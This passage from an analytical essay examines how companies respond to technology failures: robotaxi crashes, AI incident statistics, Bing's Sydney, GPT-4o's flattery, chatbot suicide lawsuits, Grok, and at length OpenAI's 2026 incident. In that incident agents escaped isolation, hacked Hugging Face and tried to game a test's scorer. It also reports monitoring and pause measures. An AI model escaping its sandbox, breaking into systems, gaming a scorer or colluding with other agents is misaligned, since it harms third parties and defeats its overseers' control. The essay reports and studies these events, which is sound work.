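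Waymo's safety record gave officials another reason not to stop it. Waymo researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury. Although this was the company's own study, outsiders can check the data on Waymo's crashes, which come from reports it has to file under NHTSA's order. Uber had no comparable record in 2018, when its cars still needed a person behind the wheel.

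### Fear of driverless cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid | Accident since the previous survey shown |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber, March 2018 |
| Published March 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 (new method) | 55% | |
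| January 2023 | 68% | |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | About 60% | |

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) linked the rise in fear in spring 2018 to the Uber death and other crashes. The AAA surveyed 1,014 people on 5–8 April, less than three weeks after Herzberg died, with a margin of error of four points (Government Technology, *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*). The ten-point rise is therefore probably real, but it was not all due to Uber, because a Tesla driver had also died in a crash in California that March (Insurance Journal, 2018). Fear was still lower than in early 2017. It had hardly fallen a year later, when AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* put it at 71%.

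The Cruise accident made no visible difference to drivers' fear of self-driving cars. The large rise had come between 2022 and January 2023, more than eight months before the accident. In *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (Puma, 2023), the AAA blamed the rise on crashes in which people had relied too much on driver assistance. Three months after the Cruise accident, the share of frightened drivers was two points lower, a change well within the survey's margin of error (Carey, *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*). Perhaps most of the people whom such an accident would frighten were already frightened. The AAA changed its method in 2021, so its figures from 2022 onwards can't be compared with earlier ones.

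Waymo's growth did not win most people over. In January 2025, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, 2025). The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which used a separate series of surveys, found that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis over that period. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened during 2026, though more of them were considering using it.

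A taxi service can grow without majority approval because it needs only a small share of a city's residents as customers. Batur and Pendyala, engineers at Arizona State University, report that about one in fourteen of the 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had ever ridden in a self-driving car. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo had been open to everyone since late 2024, only 5% of residents had recently used a driverless taxi service and most doubted its safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

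Public distrust matters more where a company needs new legislation before it can start. In February 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the state legislature. Opponents in New York only had to prevent a decision, as with Japan's idle reactors. In California they would have had to persuade the state to take working taxis off the road.

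## How AI companies respond to failures of their products

Unlike reactor meltdowns, failures of chatbots and other AI products are common enough for researchers to count how companies respond. These counts rely on three public archives: the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles; AIAAIC, a similar archive; and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to collect news reports.

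### How often companies change anything

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label what followed each of 1,060 incidents that AIAAIC had recorded before December 2024. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 9,705 entries from all three archives, with one news article per entry. In the table, the first column of figures covers every incident. The second covers only the 6,893 entries with a response that the researchers classified, and gives ranges because the figures differ between archives.

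| What followed | Xiao and colleagues | Popchanovska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% | Not comparable |
| Investigation | 34% | 30–43% |
| Legal action | 17% (lawsuits) | 34–45% (including regulators' actions) |
| Redesign of the system | 11% | Not comparable |
| Removal of content or product recall | 11% | Not comparable |
| Permanent withdrawal | 4% | Not comparable |
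| Restriction of a product or its use | Not comparable | 20–25% |
| Payment | 6% (compensation) | 13–16% (including limits on sales) |
| Explicit denial or refusal to act | Not counted separately | 3–4% |

Companies usually respond with a statement, which may be an apology, an excuse or a denial. They change the product much less often. Between 11% and 26% of incidents led to a redesign, a removal or a withdrawal. The figure is a range because one incident can lead to more than one of these.

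Companies surely deny fault more than 3–4% of the time. Popchanovska and colleagues looked for explicit denials, and journalists rarely have anything to report when a company ignores a complaint. They also meant to count a company's defence in court as legal action rather than denial.

The model found no response in 2,803 entries, or 29%. This is a poor measure of how often companies do nothing, partly because the model gave the same label to articles that did not describe an AI incident. The figure was 5% for the AI Incident Database but 35% for the OECD's monitor, which also includes general warnings that no particular company would answer. However, the study counted a promise as a response, whether or not the company kept it.

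*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found no sign that companies respond more often when one organisation is clearly responsible. It studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose editors had tagged responses to 48 of them. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. That is 16 incidents, compared with about 22 at the overall rate, a gap small enough to be chance.

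Editors had meant the tags to mark official responses from companies, but only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Most of the others recorded indirect comments to journalists, or what victims, parents and legislators did. One of the largest sets of reactions came after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, although nobody had identified the software's maker. In this case, the lack of anyone to hold responsible seems to have encouraged people to demand new laws.

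Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that could matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Only 23 incidents (1%) led to a revision that mentioned the product, technology or harm in question. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents.

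The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This would make sense if incidents affect the filings mainly when they could cost the company money. The share of incidents whose type of risk companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell for many types of risk at once after ChatGPT's release, so growing attention to AI explains the drop better than any single incident.

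Allmendinger and colleagues could not include private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and X. Their study also measures only what firms tell investors, so it misses any change to a model that a company doesn't mention in its filings.

### What the press leaves out

An incident enters one of these archives only if somebody notices the harm, blames it on AI, records it and tells someone who will publish it (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). These conditions are easily met when a chatbot gives an American user a shocking reply, but probably not when a credit-scoring model quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

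Gradual harm is especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event to report. It usually counts as an incident only when someone dies or sues.

This selection probably makes companies look more responsive than they are, but the press also misses some responses. Lawsuits and fines are public, whereas a company may retrain a model without telling anyone. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

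Counts can also rise or fall over time without any change in the products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while familiar failures gradually stop being news. Individual cases show more about what companies changed.

### Microsoft limits Sydney

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon insulted people and threatened their reputations. It compared some of them to Hitler, as O'Brien reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?* On 16 February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

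Microsoft at first played the problem down. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, it said the model sometimes copied a user's tone, but only after so much prompting that most people would never see it. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, saying very long conversations could "confuse" the model.

The limit was easy for Microsoft to impose because it required no retraining and, by the company's count, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 exchanges per conversation and 60 per day and promised to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By the end of March, the limits were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).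 By then, Microsoft had also added a counter that warned users when they were near the limit and a setting for the chatbot's tone.

There is no sign that the Sydney episode delayed GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March. OpenAI had finished training the model the previous August, so only its release could have been delayed. Microsoft then confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4 all along (Fortune, 2023). In May, Microsoft dropped the waiting list and announced that the chatbot would also answer with images and video.

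Microsoft had reacted more drastically in 2016, when it shut down an earlier chatbot, Tay, which had begun posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release. Tay was an experiment with little commercial value. Microsoft had a much stronger incentive to repair Bing's chatbot and keep it running in 2023, because it was the company's best chance in years to take customers from Google.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

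On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including absurd business plans and a decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation on 2 May. It had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in training. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward had weakened another one that limited flattery. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the model did well on standard tests and a small trial suggested that users liked the update. The company had no pre-release test for flattery, and it decided to release the update.

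OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when other measurements looked good. This went further than Microsoft's limit because it affected how OpenAI trained and approved models. But it changed the company's direction only slightly and hardly slowed its pace. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and reported that it gave flattering replies less than half as often as GPT-4o in a test designed to provoke them.

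OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that day, and many users were furious, some because they had become attached to its warmer manner. Within about a day the company promised to restore it for paying customers, and it did not retire the model there until February 2026. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but in this case a vocal group wanted the model that OpenAI itself thought too flattering.

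### Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Character.AI announced new safety measures the same day, including a notice that directs users to a crisis line. More families sued, and in December the company introduced a separate model for teenagers.

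In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. In September the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about how their chatbots affect children. Character.AI then barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, effective 25 November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

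The other prominent case concerned Adam Raine, a Californian who died in April 2025 at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On 29 September it released parental controls that let parents set quiet hours and receive an alert if their child seems to be in acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to minors.

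OpenAI still denied fault, arguing in court in November 2025 that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A company can therefore change its product in response to a death while denying fault for it. The case also shows a weakness of the large samples. The articles that Popchanovska and colleagues used for this case include OpenAI's promises, but not the parental controls that followed a month later.

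California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

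State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Raine died. When Raine's death drew publicity, the bill was already close to its final votes, which is how Kingdon thought disasters produce laws. During the year, legislators had removed the bill's ban on unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

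SB 243 regulates a product and does not limit how fast a company trains a better model or what that model can do. OpenAI released two new versions of GPT-5 in the last two months of 2025. A rival's success affected its priorities more visibly than the lawsuits did. In December, after Google released the well-received Gemini 3, Altman told staff to put off other projects and concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

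The models did change, though. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations that chatbots mishandled | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share mishandled | 60% | 33% |

A smaller share of the chatbots' conversations went badly, but the number of bad conversations grew by about two thirds because many more people used them. These figures are rough because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Their analysis gives only a 59% probability that use rose while the rate of harm fell.

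The lawsuits can explain only part of the improvement. Judging by OpenAI's own tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from about 40% to 80% with the release of GPT-5 in early August, almost three weeks before Raine's parents sued. It rose again to 92% after an October update, for which OpenAI had consulted more than 170 clinicians. The lawsuit may well have made that update more urgent.

### Grok and a reluctant company

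Microsoft, OpenAI and Character.AI all wanted to appear responsible. Elon Musk's xAI is a harder test, because Musk promoted its chatbot, Grok, as less restricted than its competitors and treated much of the criticism as an attempt at censorship.

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed instructions that had told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of users' posts. According to xAI, the underlying model was not at fault, so it only had to remove the instructions.

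xAI presented its next model, Grok 4, on schedule on 9 July, the day after the worst posts. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million and similar contracts with three rivals. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and xAI published a short one in August. This is weak evidence that peers can influence a reluctant company, though publishing a report is a much smaller concession than delaying a release.

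In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the network with Grok. Users began asking it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

This time the pressure came from governments, and it increased quickly:

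- On 9 January 2026 X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for abuse.
- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend.
- On 12 January Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January California's attorney general opened another. X announced the same day that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.
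- On 26 January the European Commission opened its own proceedings.

Officials had powers they could use immediately. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6%, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December over unrelated breaches. No comparable threat followed the antisemitic posts in July, most of which were legal in the United States.

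Governments forced xAI to restrict one feature of its Grok chatbot, but the restrictions were only partly effective, and the company's plans for larger models went ahead. In late January, after the new restrictions, Reuters reporters asked Grok for sexualised versions of photographs and told it that the people shown had not consented. It complied in 29 of 43 attempts. The scandal didn't deter investors. xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, much of it for computing power, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February.

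### Whether quick fixes prevent larger reactions

Some critics worry that a quick fix protects a company from demands for deeper change. Xiao and colleagues make part of this argument, warning that removing harmful content leaves the design flaw in place, so similar harm may recur elsewhere. A fix also removes whatever made the failure newsworthy. Sydney fits this account well, since the limit on conversations ended the alarming transcripts within days and Microsoft could relax it once the press had moved on.

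In the other cases, reactions to the same company grew stronger after each fix. Character.AI's measures of October 2024 did not prevent more lawsuits, and 13 months later it barred minors from its main product. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and faced a much more damaging lawsuit in August. Grok's antisemitic posts caused a few days of outrage, whereas its sexualised images six months later led to investigations on two continents. These sequences seem to fit Kingdon's account of runs of similar events better than the idea that the public has become indifferent.

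The later failures were also worse, so the comparison is not quite fair. A child's death or a sexualised picture of a child would have provoked a strong reaction whatever the company had done before. The fixes may still have weakened those reactions somewhat, but nobody can observe how strong the reactions would have been without the fixes.

The larger reactions also focused narrowly on protecting children. Parents, prosecutors and child-protection groups were already organised for that purpose, and they won age limits and parental controls. Sydney and GPT-4o had raised a different concern, that companies could not reliably predict how a model would behave once millions of people used it. No group of victims had an obvious interest in pursuing that concern, so a quick fix could more easily end the discussion.

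How much a company reveals about the cause of a failure may matter more than how quickly it acts. In its account of the flattering update, OpenAI disclosed that its tests had missed the problem and that it had overruled its testers' doubts. Seven more families and users sued OpenAI in November 2025, accusing it of releasing GPT-4o too early and making it dangerously flattering. Microsoft's brief posts about Sydney gave critics much less information to use against the company. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to fix its next failure just as fast but explain less.

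## What OpenAI changed after its models broke into Hugging Face

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI published a series of reports on the Hugging Face break-in that give dates for most of its mistakes and most of the changes it made afterwards. It disclosed far more than was legally cautious. The claims that flatter the company deserve scepticism.

### From the first signs to disclosure

Between May and July 2026, models that OpenAI was training or testing repeatedly left the isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first sign to 8 May, when an agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) tried and failed to get online during a training run. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet and an improvised message board, neither of which OpenAI had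 allowed.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were online again.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and, by Hugging Face's count, took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. The Decoder pointed out that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's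 discovery that its own models were responsible. Counting from 8 July, the gap was 12 days.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its investigation summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that in hindsight some early signals should have triggered a faster response. The summary says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in May.

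The decision of 27 June is the easiest to defend. ExploitGym has models attack software, so suspicious activity could have meant that the test was working. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI had evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI patched the flaws the agents had used without understanding why they kept looking for more. Uber made a similar mistake when it treated its operators' phone use as isolated lapses.

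OpenAI already had a written procedure for such events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, within days of the internal team's discovery, has a section on detecting, triaging and investigating critical safety incidents. Poor communication cannot explain everything either, if the *New York Times* was right that two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months before the break-in.

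OpenAI let a few outsiders study what its models had done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise.

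According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, the dates OpenAI had defined as the incident. The count therefore leaves out the agents that used the board in May and June, and those that kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

Six days is very little time for an investigation. The Kemeny Commission spent about six months on Three Mile Island, and the law firm that investigated Cruise interviewed 88 people. METR's team also studied the models' behaviour rather than the decisions of the people running them, so its report can't establish why staff let the test continue in June. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

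### Whether the models went "rogue"

Fortune's headlines called the agents "rogue", which suggests that they had turned against the people in charge of them. There is some truth in this, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on, and some put aside their own tasks to help the group.

But OpenAI had asked the models to hack, and for the test it had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". Greenblatt's summary fits that description. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then worked for days to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI found that these efforts were pointless, because its scoring program did not run the check the agents were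 trying to pass. Some agents refused to join in.

The dispute is partly about who was at fault. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents at AI labs. On that view, calling the models "rogue" puts too much of the blame on them. OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the causes were inadequate controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

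OpenAI's word, "misaligned", seems more accurate. The agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, using methods nobody had approved.

OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Gwern Branwen had expected a company with a product to ship to play down such an event. OpenAI didn't, perhaps partly because an alarming account also advertises how capable its models are. One of METR's investigators also concluded that the incident was a warning shot, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one people get.

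### The first pause

OpenAI imposed its broadest restriction immediately after the incident, when it stopped its frontier models from doing any research work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the pauses after the incident affected training for Astra and its successors. OpenAI used the two weeks to secure its research systems, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. The two-week pause had ended by 18 August, but many of Astra's training runs and tests had not yet moved to the more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

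The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI had given no start date. It said it wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended, and it was doing smaller runs in the meantime. This may have been the most expensive delay, but nobody can calculate its cost without knowing when the run should have begun and how many chips it would have used. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

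### New controls and their costs

Before July, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its staff used, but it did not run them on the hacking tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore already had most of the monitoring that could have limited the damage, and the incident led it to use that monitoring more widely.

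By 18 August the monitors covered every training run and test with tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs, so a test that occupies 10,000 chips would need roughly another 2,000 for its monitors. The actual figure varies a lot between kinds of work.

OpenAI also made pausing the default response to its most serious alerts. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. On 27 June, the test had continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. Japan applied a similar default to its reactors after Fukushima.

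OpenAI also tightened its research security. It separated risky work from the internet and its other networks, removed shared services that agents might exploit, and reduced permanent access rights. It began using its own models to continuously attack these barriers. It also moved staff into security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many.

Some of OpenAI's changes were to training. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that its models were too reluctant to give up. It expanded training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it started teaching models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

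OpenAI centralised its existing plan for responding to safety incidents. The new rules were to set out when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These changes addressed the failures of May and June, when the people who saw the warning signs were in different teams from those who could have acted on them.

On 16 September OpenAI added deadlines for disclosing incidents to the public. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the company promised to disclose straightforward ones within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex incidents, mostly those involving other companies, take longer. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents the same day, the earliest from the previous October. The deadlines are voluntary, but they give outsiders a specific commitment to check.

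### A second escape

On 20 September, despite the new controls, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's August improvements had been insufficient.

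That is plainly true of the isolation, but OpenAI responded much better than it had in the spring. Its monitors caught the agent, and the company published a report on 25 September, five days after the event, whereas the public had waited three months to learn about the activity that staff noticed in late May. The agent had also done far less harm than those in July. However, Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If so, the monitors may have missed the more serious event.

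OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system with further attacks, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company's "safety case" for the training run, a structured argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Because OpenAI had written this assumption down, it was clear exactly which part of the argument was false.

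Three days after that report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use, as an aspiration for AI. It was still working on a framework, so this was not yet a rule that could stop a run.

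The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The run in which the agent escaped was paused for 11 days, and the other work, which OpenAI stopped later, for somewhat less. OpenAI first described the rebuilt training environment on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, after using its strongest models to look for ways out of it.

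On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes reported that research models now train without live internet access and that monitors follow everything the most capable ones do. If a research model gets online anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, and the most capable models also stop if the halting system becomes unavailable. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before its public release. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

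### The break-in or Astra?

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and Astra's possible "Critical" rating for hacking. They are easier to distinguish by the dates than by the company's statements.

The break-in must explain why OpenAI's two-week pause in training began, because the evidence about Astra came later. Kahn reports that the pause began in late July. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, refers to tests from "the past few days" and says that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Even if the pause began on 31 July, half of it was over before OpenAI reached that conclusion.

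| Change | Date | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on research work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | About 20 July | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | From late July | Break-in, perhaps with Astra towards the end |
| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level | By 18 August | Break-in |
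| Strictest isolation for Astra, and monitoring of all its tool use | After 7 August | Astra |
| Largest planned run on hold | By 18 August | Both, in unknown proportions |
| Deadlines for disclosing incidents | 16 September | Break-in and the cases discovered after it |
| Pause for the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Second escape |

OpenAI played down the connection, telling reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported the company's view that they were part of a broader tightening of standards. Some of this work had begun earlier. In a July post about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI described pausing access to an internal model, writing new tests based on the model's mistakes, and restoring access under closer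 monitoring.

Still, any company would rather describe a change as a planned improvement than admit that an accident forced it. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote more directly that it was strengthening safeguards "in response to this incident and, separately," Astra's capabilities.

The break-in also made a slowdown over Astra harder to avoid and probably longer. Fortune wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, but the framework requires only sufficient safeguards. A lab that trusted its isolated environment could have argued that it already had them and kept training. OpenAI could hardly argue that in August, three weeks after its models had escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company.

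It is less clear what would have happened without the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents had been getting online since May, and OpenAI later found dozens of other cases in which they had acted without permission, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Even without the break-in, another victim might have complained a few weeks later. If so, the break-in mainly led OpenAI to discover the problem sooner, before it had spent long testing Astra, a better hacker, in the same environment.

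According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry instead credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", a July open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The letter may have made a pause easier to defend inside OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. But OpenAI had announced its first restrictions a week before the letter appeared, and Fortune reports that the incidents prompted the letter. The letter is therefore better seen as one of the ways the incidents influenced OpenAI.

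### What happened to the releases

The slowdown was limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed on 19 August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions, "but neither is stopping".

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing its doubts, and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). OpenAI was still allowed to release a model with that rating, and it judged for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient.

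OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It probably set these conditions more because of Astra's rating than because of the break-in. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the conditions with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model, so OpenAI had a precedent.

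Axios noted in August that Astra's planned release date was unclear, so outsiders can't say how many days the release was delayed. OpenAI had good reason to hurry, since it was presenting Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models.

OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Despite the second pause and the delayed model, GPT-6.2 came out about ten weeks after GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra also has a Critical rating for cybersecurity. That rating had been a reason to slow development in August, but by November two flagship models had it. OpenAI was still near the front after the pauses. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models, behind one of Anthropic's.

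However, release dates may understate the delay. Much of the training for a model released in early September happens before late July, so a pause in between can affect only the final stages. The large run that OpenAI postponed in August might have contributed to a model due months later. If so, the delay would show up only in that model's release date, and people might well attribute it to something else by then.

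### A resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

The company's record since July supports much of that reply. It had paused training twice, and it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra at about the time Robinson left. But better controls do not fully answer a complaint about culture. In June OpenAI's alarm worked, staff traced it to the right test, and the company had a written plan for serious incidents, but it still let the test continue. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether people in the same position would now stop a test that a release depended on, and Robinson had inside knowledge of the company.

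## Whether the rest of the industry slowed down

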